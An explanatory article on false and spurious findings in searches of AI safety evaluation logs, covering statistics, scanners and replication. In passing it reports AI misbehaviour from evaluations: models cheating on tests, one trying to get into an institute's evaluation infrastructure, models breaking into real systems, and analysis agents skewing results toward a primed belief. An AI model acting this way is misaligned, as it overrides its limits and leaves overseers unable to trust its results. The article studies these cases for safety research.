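# Spurious discoveries from searching AI safety evaluation logs

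## Evaluation logs, and what makes a pattern in them spurious

An evaluation log is the stored record of a test of an AI system. AI companies, government institutes and independent researchers produce these logs when they check how a model behaves. Analysts later search the logs for patterns in how AI systems misbehave, such as a type of request that gets past a model's safeguards unusually often, or a tendency to cheat more on long tasks than on short ones. They increasingly use language models for this search.

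Some patterns in evaluation logs are spurious, meaning that they do not predict what AI systems will do in unseen transcripts. A safety team that dismisses every pattern will miss the real ones, but if it believes a spurious one, it may spend months fixing a weakness that does not exist or rank one model above another because of an accident in the data.

### What the logs contain

A log is made up of transcripts, each the full record of one test run or conversation. Many transcripts come from agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent's transcript typically contains the task instruction, the agent's own commentary, its tool calls and what those tools returned, according to *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation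 of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide the same material into inputs, execution and outputs. They count grading as an output and want logs to include the grader's instructions and decision as well as the score, because graders vary. Logs also contain metadata, such as the model's name, the time, the length of the run and any error codes.

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system misbehave, and a red-teaming database is a log of many such attempts. Two public competitions show how large these databases get. The security company Gray Swan AI ran both on its online platform, with backing from UK AISI and several AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the earlier one, which lasted from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes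 the later one.

| | 2025 competition | 2026 paper's competition |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | about 1,800,000 | 271,588 after removal of duplicates |
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| AI models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Successful attacks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |

*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that such competitions exist to measure how well defences hold up against people who adapt their attacks. The organisers did not set out to build a balanced data set. Participants in the smaller competition could try an attack and see the model's response before deciding whether to submit the attempt for a verdict. Dziemian and colleagues therefore count 271,588 chats but only 67,634 submissions. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of the chats and 12.8%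 of the submissions, so a success rate from this database means little unless the analyst states the denominator. Participants also moved freely between models and scenarios, and a small number of skilled people had an outsized influence on the results.

Logs from ordinary testing can be larger still. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) draws on 345,667 publicly released agent runs from 21 benchmarks and 80 models. In its assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests, Anthropic describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts. Individual transcripts can also be long. UK AISI collected 6,390 transcripts from agents built on nine models attempting 71 cybersecurity tasks, and many were as long as a novel.

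### How analysts search them

The simplest method is keyword search. Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that UK AISI built with the software group Meridian Labs, can search every message for a list of phrases. The *Inspect Scout* documentation gives the examples "password", "secret" and "token". Keyword search takes little compute, but it finds only the phrases the analyst thought to include.

A scanner is any automated method that labels transcripts for a behaviour. It can be as crude as a keyword match, but the word more often refers to a language model working from a rubric, a written definition of the behaviour with examples. Inspect Scout includes several ready-made scanners, and UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists scanners for refusals, for signs that a model knows it is under test, and for calls to tools that are not there. CAISI built its own to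 look for cheating because it had too many transcripts for people to read. In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), the reviewing models receive the rubric, the transcript, the original score and information about the intended solution. Each returns a judgement with a justification and a confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI then combines the reviewers' scores and reports the cases with an average confidence of at least 5. The resulting yes-or-no label therefore depends on the rubric's definition, several models' readings and the choice of cut-off.

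Large searches combine the two methods. Anthropic first scanned its 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. An earlier and much smaller search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a further incident.

An analyst can also query the whole database in ordinary language, without a rubric, using a tool such as Docent, from the research organisation Transluce. One sample request is for the main reasons why one coding model underperforms another. Docent groups and reads the relevant runs, then returns a report that cites them. Transluce warns that a language model asked to compare two runs is likely to come up with a difference whether or not a valid one exists, and advises using such comparisons to propose hypotheses, not to validate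 them.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most complete procedure so far for this kind of work and illustrates it with a case in which agents did worse than expected on cybersecurity exercises.

1. Define the purpose. The team wanted to know whether it could trust the scores.
2. Prepare the database. After removing incomplete runs it had 1,247 transcripts, from four models and 15 exercises.
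3. Explore the logs. Reading low-scoring runs, the team noticed agents declining key steps as too dangerous.
4. Refine the question. "Can the scores be trusted?" became a question about refusals, with a list of signs to look for.
5. Develop a scanner. A language model sorted each transcript into one of four grades, from no refusal to persistent refusal.
6. Validate the scanner by comparing its labels with a person's.
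7. Use the results, for instance to rerun the affected tasks or to test whether some tasks provoke more refusals than others.

The procedure is meant for exploratory search, which looks through existing data for patterns that nobody specified beforehand, although Dubois and colleagues note that most of the steps also suit a study designed around a hypothesis. The analyst draws the question in step 4 from the transcripts read in step 3, and an analyst who has only one log will answer it in step 7 with those same transcripts. Dubois and colleagues say that exploration alone is not rigorous evidence, and they ask for proper statistics at the end. But a statistical test of a pattern is biased towards confirming it when run on the data that suggested it. A confirmatory test avoids this bias by using a fixed method to test one stated pattern on data that played no part in suggesting it.

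Automated systems can run the same loop quickly. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Scale AI in which some language-model agents read a sample of transcripts and propose hypotheses, and others test each hypothesis on every transcript in the collection. One example of its output is the claim that 84% (94 of 112) of the wrong answers in which a model had used Python came from code that ran without error but modelled the problem wrongly. Counting cases across the whole collection is an advance on generalising from a few runs. However, the collection still includes the sample that prompted the hypothesis, and a count from one collection cannot show whether the pattern would hold in another.

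### Four kinds of claim

People who search logs make claims of quite different strength, often in the same document and in similar language.

An incident is one documented case. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports one in which a model, during a test that an accidental fault had made impossible to solve, wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure. If the transcript is authentic and the reading of it is correct, the claim is true regardless of any statistics.

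A prevalence is the rate at which something occurs in a set of logs. For example, CAISI found that in at least 0.3% of its logs from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, the AI system had solved the task by cheating.

An association is a difference in rates between conditions. For example, Kirgis and colleagues studied logs from a simulated airline help desk and found that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in when a customer pressed for something company policy forbade. This difference comes from only 13 tasks.

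A condition causes a behaviour if changing the condition changes the behaviour. Anthropic reran its model Claude Opus 4.7 from points partway through one of the break-ins, adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and the model went ahead much less often. Because Anthropic had added the clues itself, it could attribute the drop to them. Many causal claims about logs have not been tested this way. For example, UK AISI found that more capable models did not cheat more, and suggested that the way developers train a model affects its cheating. This is plausible but, as far as its post shows, a guess. Kirgis and colleagues advise against making causal claims without an experiment or something close to one.

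*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between failure cases, which are noteworthy instances, and failure modes, which are predictive relationships between a model's inputs and outputs. Ten transcripts in which a model gave dangerous advice to someone posing as a nurse are ten failure cases. They do not establish the failure mode "this model gives dangerous advice more often to people who pose as nurses", because the model may give such advice just as often to everyone else. Below, a "pattern" is a predictive claim that a behaviour is more or less frequent under some condition, both in the transcripts on file and in those not yet seen. A "finding" is a pattern that an analyst has picked out of a search and declared present.

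### Measuring false findings

The statistical terms are easier to follow with an invented database of 20,000 transcripts of attacks on four AI models, 100 from each of 200 attackers. Of these transcripts, 5%, or 1,000, end in harmful compliance, meaning that the model did the harmful thing the attacker wanted. The database is far smaller than that of either real competition, and real attackers contribute very unequal numbers of transcripts.

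Suppose an analyst of the example database wonders whether attacks succeed more often when the message mentions a deadline. In this invented case, 2,000 transcripts mention one, and 120 of those (6.0%) end in harmful compliance. Among the other 18,000 transcripts, 880 (4.9%) do.

The null hypothesis is the assumption that the pattern is absent, here that mentioning a deadline makes no difference. The p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those seen if the null hypothesis were true. A standard comparison of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.03, meaning that if deadlines made no difference, a gap at least this wide in either direction would turn up about three times in a hundred. The calculation treats every transcript as an independent draw, which is an optimistic assumption when each attacker supplied 100 of them. The 0.03 is not the probability that deadlines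 are irrelevant, because the p-value is calculated by assuming that they are.

By convention, many analysts declare a finding when the p-value falls below 0.05. At that threshold, when no pattern exists, a valid test will wrongly report one at most 5% of the time. Power is the probability that a test detects a real pattern of a given size. If deadlines raised the success rate from 4.9% to 6.0%, a test on a database of this size and make-up would detect the increase a little less than 60% of the time, so a search that finds nothing may have missed a real pattern.

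Suppose an analyst uses the example database to answer 100 such questions, and suppose we also know the correct answer to each, which no real analyst does.

| | Declared a finding | Not declared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern absent | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Pattern present | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The false discovery proportion is the share of the findings declared in one search that are false. Here it is 4 out of 12, or one third, even though the test wrongly passed only 4 of the 90 absent patterns, which is less than 5%. The false discovery proportion is higher because it is a share of the 12 findings, which are all that a reader of the analyst's report sees.

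The false discovery rate, or FDR, is the average of that proportion over imagined repeats of the whole search. With *V* for the number of false findings and *R* for the number of findings declared, Madras and colleagues write it, following the statisticians Benjamini and Hochberg, as

FDR = E[ *V* / max(*R*, 1) ]

where E stands for the expected value, and the "max" makes the proportion zero when a search declares nothing. They also point out a difficulty with power in open-ended searches. Nobody can list all the real behaviours of a model, so nobody can say what share of them a search has found, and they count true discoveries instead. When they measured the FDR of language-model searches that declare patterns without a statistical test, it came out between about 0.4 and 0.95.

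The FDR differs from the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of making at least one false finding. With 90 absent patterns, independent tests and a threshold of 0.05, that chance is 1 − 0.95<sup>90</sup>, or about 99%. The analyst is almost certain to report something false, even though most of the findings in the table are true. A search that always produced 100 findings, exactly one of them false, would have an FDR of 1% and a family-wise error rate of 100%. The two measures are equal when every pattern is absent, because any finding is then false. Controlling the FDR is reasonable for a list of leads to follow up, where a few false findings are tolerable, but the family-wise error rate makes more sense if a single false finding could hold back a release or condemn a product.

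### Four ways a pattern can be spurious

These error rates apply to patterns that arise by chance. An analyst who tests 100 features that make no difference should expect about five to pass the 0.05 threshold. Chance is the most familiar source of spurious patterns and the one statistical tests address directly, but there are three others, and a very small p-value does not rule them out.

Wrong labels can create a spurious pattern. Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals using three phrases, including "sorry" and "not able", and missed clear refusals because models word them differently, especially across generations. An analyst who trusted those counts could report that newer models refuse less often when only the wording of their refusals has changed. The remedy is to check the scanner against human judgement.

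The structure of the data can also produce a spurious pattern. Suppose that one unusually skilled attacker in the example database mentions a deadline in all 100 of their attempts and succeeds in 25. Without that person, 1,900 transcripts mention a deadline and 95 of them (5.0%) end in harmful compliance, almost the same rate as the 4.9% for messages with no deadline. The pattern came from one attacker's skill rather than from deadlines. Data from real competitions can have similar problems. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* notes that OpenAI's o3 model joined the 2025 competition late, which may have inflated the success rate against it.

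Finally, a pattern can be real in the log but not hold under new conditions. Dziemian and colleagues ran ten of their 13 models with extended reasoning off, to avoid disadvantaging models without the feature. A weakness found this way might shrink or vanish in a product with reasoning on. Anthropic faced the same problem when it rebuilt one of its incidents as a simulation. Two newer models took harmful actions less often there than the model from the original incident. Whenever they did take one, they had first stated that the environment was simulated, and the company is cautious about what that implies for the real world.

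Repeating the test on the same kind of data exposes only patterns that arose by chance. Suppose the analyst collects another 20,000 transcripts from the same 200 attackers, with the same scanner and the same four models in the same settings. A chance pattern will usually disappear. But the scanner will make the same mistakes, the skilled attacker will still mention deadlines and succeed, and the settings in which the pattern would have failed will still be untested.

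## Estimating how many findings from a search are false

An analyst can estimate how many findings from a search are false before checking any of them. The estimate depends on the fraction of questions whose pattern is real, the power of the tests, and the p-value threshold for declaring a finding. It covers only chance errors, so it assumes the labels are right and the test suits the structure of the data.

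### The calculation

Suppose an analyst tests the example database for 1,000 patterns, of which 50 are real. The tests have 60% power, and the significance threshold is 0.05. The tests will detect about 60% of the 50 real patterns, or 30. They will also give false positives on about 5% of the other 950, or 47.5. The analyst therefore declares about 77.5 findings, and 61% of them are false.

With *π* for the fraction of questions whose pattern is real and *α* for the threshold, the general formula is

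expected false share = *α*(1 − *π*) / [*α*(1 − *π*) + power × *π*]

This is a ratio of two expected counts, which in a large search is almost the same as the false discovery rate. The number of questions does not appear in it, so asking 100,000 questions instead of 1,000 leaves the false share unchanged as long as the same fraction of them concern real patterns. In practice that fraction tends to fall as a search goes on, because analysts usually try their most plausible ideas first.

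Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, applied this reasoning to medical research and made it widely known. He showed that a finding is more likely true than false only if power × *R* is greater than *α*, where *R* is the odds that a relationship is real (the number of real relationships divided by the number of absent ones). In the example, *R* is 50/950, or about 0.053, and power × *R* is 0.6 × 0.053, or about 0.032. This is below the *α* of 0.05, so a finding is more likely false than true.

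A stricter threshold reduces the share of findings that are false but misses more real patterns. Suppose the analyst lowers the threshold to 0.001 and power drops to 20%. The search now yields 10 true findings and about 1 false one, so roughly 9% are false, but it misses 40 of the 50 real patterns. How far power drops depends on how much the real patterns differ in strength. Power of 20% is reasonable if some are much stronger than others. If all 50 were equally strong, power would fall to about 14%, and about 12% of the findings would be false.

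### The fraction of real patterns

Analysts can choose the threshold and calculate power for a pattern of a given size. But they rarely know what fraction of their questions concern real patterns, and the estimate of how many findings are false depends heavily on that fraction.

| Questions whose pattern is real | False share at threshold 0.05, power 60% | False share at threshold 0.001, power 20% |
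|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 83% |
| 1 in 100 | 89% | 33% |
| 5 in 100 | 61% | 9% |
| 10 in 100 | 43% | 4% |
| 20 in 100 | 25% | 2% |
| 50 in 100 | 8% | 0.5% |

A short list of questions, each with a reason behind it, might belong near the bottom of the table, while thousands of hypotheses that a language model proposes from a sample of transcripts could easily belong near the top. An analyst who does not know which row applies should report the result for several rows.

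The search itself gives some information about the missing number. Schimmack and Bartoš (2023), in *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals*, use a result by Sorić that gives the largest false share compatible with a given rate of discovery. With *d* for the number of findings divided by the number of questions tested, the formula is

largest false share = [(1 − *d*) / *d*] × [*α* / (1 − *α*)]

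The false share is largest when power is 100%, because every question without a finding is then one whose pattern is absent. In the example, *d* is 77.5/1,000 and the maximum false share is 63%, close to the true 61%. The analyst can calculate this maximum without knowing how many patterns are real. It varies somewhat by chance, and would be 70% if the search happened to produce 70 findings and 57% if it produced 85.

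However, the formula works only if the analyst counts every question. If the analyst recorded only 200 of the 1,000 questions, including all those that led to findings, the formula would give a largest possible false share of 8% for the same 77.5 findings.

### Objections to the calculation

Ioannidis based the claim in his title on bias as well as chance. He added a term, *u*, for the share of analyses that should have found nothing but are reported as findings because of flaws in design, analysis or reporting. With *u* at 10%, the false share in the example rises from 61% to 81%. The stricter threshold no longer helps, since 87% of the findings under it are false, because bias alone causes about 95 of the absent patterns to be reported as findings.

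Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a reply also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agreed that more claims are false than many people suspect, but did not accept Ioannidis's argument as proof that most are. They objected that his bias term weakens the evidence from every study so much that no study can be convincing. They pointed out that the only kinds of study whose findings came out more likely true than false were those he had given at least even odds at the start. They also objected that he treated all results below 0.05 alike, whether the p-value was 0.04 or 0.001.

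Ioannidis (2007) replied that his equations work with any significance threshold and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. He defended the bias term by saying that many studies had documented such bias. He also noted that, under his equations, a finding cannot be more likely true than false unless *u* is smaller than *R*, however good the tests are.

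The 61% is an average over strong and weak results, so the objection about p-values matters to anyone judging a single claim. If the 50 real patterns are equally strong, the 77.5 findings divide as follows.

| p-value of the finding | True | False | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 12.1 | 38.0 | 76% |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 10.9 | 8.6 | 44% |
| below 0.001 | 7.0 | 0.95 | 12% |

A finding with a p-value of 0.03 from such a search is thus probably false, and one below 0.001 is probably true.

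Whether the bias term *u* is too harsh depends on where the bias comes from. A scanner that mislabels one model's refusals, or a skilled attacker who favours one kind of message, can produce a tiny p-value in a large log, so a stricter threshold does little to reduce this bias. Bias from trying several analyses and keeping the best one shrinks as the threshold tightens. A fixed *u* therefore suits bias from scanners or attackers better than bias from choosing among analyses.

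Other critics estimated the share of false findings from data instead of assuming the quantities that determine it. Jager and Leek (2013), in *Empirical estimates suggest most published medical research is true*, collected p-values from the abstracts of five leading medical and epidemiology journals from 2000 to 2010. P-values between 0 and 0.05 are spread evenly when there is no real effect and cluster near zero when there is one. By modelling the p-values as a mixture of these two patterns, they estimated that 14% of the reported positive results were false. Schimmack and Bartoš looked only at clinical trials, corrected for the tendency to publish positive results, and estimated that at most 13% were false, with an uncertainty range of 8% to 21% for that maximum.

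These estimates are strong evidence against the claim that most findings in leading medical journals are false, but much weaker evidence about searches of evaluation logs. Schimmack and Bartoš estimate that about 30% of the trials' tests would have succeeded before any selection for publication, compared with under 8% in the example. A clinical trial is expensive and usually tests a treatment that someone already has reason to believe works, while querying a log costs almost nothing.

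These estimates treat each pattern as either real or absent, but most conditions probably make some difference, however small. Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022), in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, simulated effects of continuously varying size and counted a finding as true only if its effect exceeded a minimum size of interest. Ioannidis had calculated that 20% of findings would be true in a well-powered exploratory study with some bias and one real effect for every ten absent ones. The simulations gave between 17% and 20%, depending on how the effects were distributed. Most findings from such a study would therefore still be false when effects vary continuously in size, although the analyst must decide what size of difference is worth knowing about.

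### False findings and failed repeats

A repeat of the test can miss a real pattern, so a finding that fails to replicate isn't necessarily false. A false finding can also replicate by luck. Suppose the analyst retests all 77.5 findings on new transcripts, with 80% power and the same 0.05 threshold.

| | Passes the repeat | Fails the repeat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True finding | 24 | 6 | 30 |
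| False finding | 2.4 | 45.1 | 47.5 |
| Total | 26.4 | 51.1 | 77.5 |

About 66% of the findings fail to repeat, although only 61% are false. If the repeats had 40% power, 18 of the 30 true findings would fail, and the overall failure rate would rise to 81%. A failure rate therefore means little unless the analyst also states the power of the repeats.

Passing a repeat is strong evidence that a finding is real, because only 9% of the 26.4 findings that pass are false, compared with 61% before. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) made this point in response to Ioannidis in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*.

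### Exaggerated effects

On average, the real patterns that a search finds also look stronger than they are, because a weak pattern passes the threshold mainly when chance exaggerates it.

When the analyst of the example database compares messages that mention a deadline with those that do not, the difference in success rates must reach about 1.0 percentage point to pass the 0.05 threshold. Suppose the true effect of mentioning a deadline is to raise the success rate by 0.5 points. The test will detect this effect about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measured difference will be at least 1.0 point, twice the true effect, and will average about 1.3 points.

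The exaggeration ratio is the average factor by which statistically significant results overstate the true effect (Gelman and Carlin, 2014, *Beyond Power Calculations*). It is 1.12 when power is 80%, and exaggeration becomes a serious problem when power falls below about 50%. The ratio is about 2.5 in the deadline case and about 1.3 in the main example, which has 60% power. With the 0.001 threshold and 20% power, the main example's ratio rises to about 1.6, so the stricter threshold produces fewer false findings but exaggerates the true ones more.

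Gelman and Carlin's own example is a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had daughters 8 percentage points more often than other parents (p = 0.015). Earlier research on births had typically found differences of about 1 point, and ordinary factors such as parental age and birth order had produced differences of no more than about 2. Even if the true difference were a full point, a statistically significant result from a survey of this size would overstate it about eightfold on average and have a 19% chance of pointing in the wrong direction.

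They recommend judging a result against an effect size taken from outside the data, because selection has distorted the measured effect. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* disputes that their measures are useful for designing or interpreting studies, and recommends testing whether an effect exceeds a stated minimum. With either approach, the analyst has to decide what size of effect is plausible or important without relying on the search result.

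Exaggeration also causes repeats to fail. An analyst who believed the 1.3-point difference and collected enough new transcripts to detect it with 80% power would have only about 19% power to detect the real difference of 0.5 points. The repeat would probably fail, and the analyst might discard a real pattern.

### Counting questions that nobody recorded

The calculations so far assume that analysts know how many questions they asked during a search, but in most searches they ask many more than anyone writes down. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, showed how much this matters with a deliberately absurd experiment. They played each of 20 students one of two songs and reported, with a p-value of 0.040, that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people almost a year and a half younger. The data were real, but they got this result by making several reasonable-looking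 choices after seeing the data.

They then simulated data with no real effect and measured how often a researcher who made such choices would find a statistically significant effect at the 0.05 threshold. Each choice has a counterpart in log analysis.

| Choice in the simulation | False positive rate | A similar choice in a log search |
|---|---|---|
| Use either of two related outcomes, or their average | 9.5% | Try two rubrics for harmful compliance |
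| Add observations if the first test fails | 7.7% | Test again when more transcripts arrive |
| Adjust for gender, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% | Adjust for the model attacked, or look for a difference between models |
| Drop one of three conditions, or keep them all | 12.6% | Leave out one type of attack |
| All four | 60.7% | All four |

Lowering the threshold to 0.01 cut the last figure to 21.5%. In a separate simulation, a researcher who started with 10 observations per group and tested again after adding one to each group, up to 50 per group, found a false effect 22% of the time. Checking a dashboard that recalculates a p-value every day can lead to the same mistake.

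An analyst can recover a rough count of the unrecorded questions in the following way.

- **Glances at a chart.** Count the comparisons that could have caught the eye. A chart of success rates for 12 types of attack on each of four models has 48 bars, so looking for an unusual bar asks about 48 questions.
- **Dropped rubrics.** Count every question answered with a rubric that was later abandoned, unless the analyst dropped it before seeing any results.
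- **Subgroups.** Count each one examined, including those that showed nothing.
- **Reworded prompts.** Count each version of a prompt that returned an answer about the data.

These numbers multiply. Suppose the analyst of the example database checks the deadline pattern in all transcripts together and in each of the four models, using three definitions of a deadline and two rubrics for harmful compliance, with and without repeated attempts. The analyst has then run 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 60 analyses. Because these overlap heavily, they offer fewer chances of error than 60 independent tests would, so the raw count is a cautious figure. In Simmons and colleagues' simulation, three tests on related outcomes gave a false positive rate of 9.5%, where three independent tests would have given 14%.

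Prompts are especially easy to overlook because rewording a request does not feel like running a new analysis. *Prompt-Hacking* (Kosch and Feger, 2025), an opinion paper, compares rewording prompts to p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until its p-value passes the significance threshold. It recommends that researchers record every prompt on the way to the final one, and it advises against using language models for most data analysis. Recording prompts is easy, but avoiding language models is hard when a log is too large for people to read.

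A complete list of the analyses a researcher ran can still be too short, because it leaves out those they would have run if the data had looked different. Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that this problem can arise even when a researcher runs only one analysis, if the data influenced which analysis seemed natural.

Suppose the analyst expects time pressure to make attacks more successful. A chart suggests that deadlines matter most for one of the four models, and the analyst can think of a good reason why that model would be vulnerable. The analyst runs one test, on that model. If deadlines make no difference to any of the four, the chance of a p-value below 0.05 is still about 18.5%, because the analyst used the chart to pick the largest of four differences.

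Gelman and Loken acknowledge that it can seem unfair to criticise people for analyses they never ran. They reply that a p-value is a statement about data that never occurred, so it depends on what the researcher would have done with such data. They do not accuse anyone of cheating, and they consider it sensible to refine a hypothesis after seeing the data, but they object to taking the resulting p-value at face value. They say the problem is small where real differences are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. An evaluation log may be big, but analysts often split it into small groups, and a scanner's labels can be noisy.

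### AI agents as analysts

An AI agent can run in minutes the variations that would take a person days. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, measured how far this flexibility can shift an agent's findings towards a conclusion it has been primed to expect. They chose four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 a public data set for each. They included in each agent's instructions a short paragraph stating a belief on one side of the dispute. They also gave every agent the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and did not tell any agent to reach a particular result.

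Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. Twenty agents took each side of each question, making 160 reports in all.

Agents with opposite beliefs reported systematically different results on all four questions. On immigration, the average gap between the two sides was 72% of the gap among 42 human research teams that had analysed the same data. A smaller gap also appeared after the researchers shuffled the data to break any link between immigration and attitudes, and it could only have come from the agents' choices. The two sides began with nearly identical results, which diverged over the ten rounds as the agents tried different kinds of model. The gap widened further when the agents chose which model to report.

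Reading the reports would not have exposed the problem. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%). Three human experts judged each report in a sample of 40, and 31 reports (78%) passed with a majority. The experts often disagreed. Like readers of a published paper, they and the AI reviewer saw a summary of the chosen analysis but not the other 99 analyses.

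Explicitly telling agents what to find can also produce opposite results. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) asked one agent to show that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and another to show no connection. Both agents used the same health survey and had to keep to defensible methods. The first reported a p-value of 0.0006 and the second 0.855. This is a single demonstration, but it shows that even a very small p-value is weak evidence when the agent knows which answer its user wants.

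The evidence on milder prompting is mixed. According to Miao and colleagues, two earlier studies found that agents inflated their estimates when explicitly pushed to, but shifted them only modestly when the prompt hinted at a direction. The amount of searching may explain the mixed results. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, a stated belief had almost no effect in the first round but a large effect by the tenth.

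Agents also make statistical errors unrelated to a preferred answer. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) built P-Bench, a test of 425 tasks in economics, biology and medicine. An agent receives a question and a data set, chooses a statistical method, and reports a p-value and whether to reject the null hypothesis. The hard tasks need careful modelling or contain traps such as extreme values. The stricter score requires both the right decision and a p-value close to the reference answer. The researchers also trained a small model, Fisher-R1, for this work.

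| Model | Right decision, easy tasks | Right decision, hard tasks | Decision and p-value right, easy tasks | Decision and p-value right, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 58.3% | 64.7% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9% | 46.8% | 54.2% | 26.3% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4% | 65.8% | 64.2% | 33.0% |

A score of 58.3% is poor because there are only two possible decisions. In one task, GPT-5.4 identified a few extreme values but still used a method sensitive to them, and reported a false association. Newer models may do better. But some of the hard tasks resemble evaluation logs because they contain groups of related observations, like the 100 transcripts from each attacker in the example database. P-Bench tests one hypothesis at a time and does not check whether an agent corrects for testing many, so a high score would not show that an agent can be trusted to search a log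 unsupervised.

An advantage of agents over human analysts is that software can record everything they try. The immigration agents produced over 6,000 analyses, and 4,392 remained after quality checks and review. Of these, 71% pointed to a negative effect of immigration on support for welfare and the rest to a positive one. Miao, Pritchard and Zou use these analyses to calculate an "m-value" for any reported result, which is twice the share of acceptable analyses with results at least as extreme in the same direction. A low m-value means that few other reasonable analyses of the same data would have given such an extreme result. If the human teams had reported typical analyses, about 5% of their results would have had m-values below 0.05. The actual figure was 13.5%, and among their statistically significant results it was 40%.

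An m-value is a cheap check on selective reporting. Each agent's run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, and the whole reference collection for the immigration question cost about $100. An m-value does not show whether a result is true, since the best analysis may be an unusual one, and it depends on which analyses the agents happened to try.

An analyst can also check a log search by randomly reassigning the harmful-compliance labels in a copy of the log, so that no real pattern remains. The same agent then searches the copy with the same instructions, and any finding it reports is false. If the agent reports 40 findings from the shuffled copy and 50 from the real log, chance could account for most of the 50. Simple shuffling also removes patterns caused by a skilled attacker or a faulty scanner, so the check measures only errors due to chance.

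### Logging every query

The practical rule is to record each question before seeing its answer, and to state the total number of questions alongside any finding. Each entry should contain:

- the question in one sentence, and the person or agent asking it
- the exact code, prompt or rubric, with the version of any model used
- the transcripts covered, and any left out
- the number of comparisons the output will show
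- the result, added afterwards, even if it was nothing of interest
- what the analyst did next and why.

An entry for the chart described above could be as short as "Success rate by attack type and model, all transcripts, 48 comparisons. Nothing followed up." When an AI agent does the analysis, the software that runs its code should write the log, because the agent's own summary may leave out analyses it abandoned.

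The total is the number of questions in the formula for the largest false share. The formula's counts of questions and findings must use the same unit. If the analyst counts 60 versions of the deadline analysis as 60 questions, every version that passed the threshold counts as a finding, including those left out of the report. Any formal correction for multiple questions also starts from the total.

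A query log cannot record the analyses that the analyst would have run if the data had looked different. Before opening the data, the analyst should therefore also list the results that would count as support for the hypothesis, such as an effect in all models, in any one model, or only in long conversations. Without that list, the logged total is only a minimum for the number of analyses that could have produced a finding.

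## How often findings have failed to replicate in other sciences

Any estimate of how many findings are false depends on a guess about how many of the tested patterns were real. Researchers in several sciences have avoided that guess by repeating published studies and counting how often the original result recurred.

### The large replication projects

The Open Science Collaboration, in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three psychology journals. Its 270 members usually chose the last experiment in an article, used the original materials where they could get them, and asked the original authors to review the plan before collecting data. Ninety-seven of the original studies had reported a positive result. The replications had an average power of 92% to detect effects of the reported size, so about 89 of the 97 should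 have succeeded if the findings were true and the estimates accurate, but only 35 did. Results replicated more often in cognitive psychology (21 of 42) than in social psychology (14 of 55). Findings with lower original p-values also tended to replicate more often, and surprising findings less often.

Two projects in economics and the wider social sciences had higher success rates. In *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in Economics* (2016), Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated 18 experiments from two leading economics journals, with at least 90% power to detect each original effect. In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018), Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues repeated 21 experiments with samples about five times as large as the originals.

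Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, planned to repeat 193 laboratory experiments from 53 prominent papers but completed only 50, from 23 papers. Many of these experiments measured several effects, and the researchers could compare significance tests for 97 positive effects. Based on statistical power, about 87% of these repeats should have succeeded, but 43% did.

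The newest and broadest results come from SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports SCORE's attempts to replicate claims from 164 papers, selected from those published in 54 journals from 2009 to 2018. The typical replication had over 99% power to detect the original effect. About half of the papers' findings replicated, and nearly 10% of replications found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Replications that used existing data from another source succeeded about as often (51%) as those that collected new data (48%).

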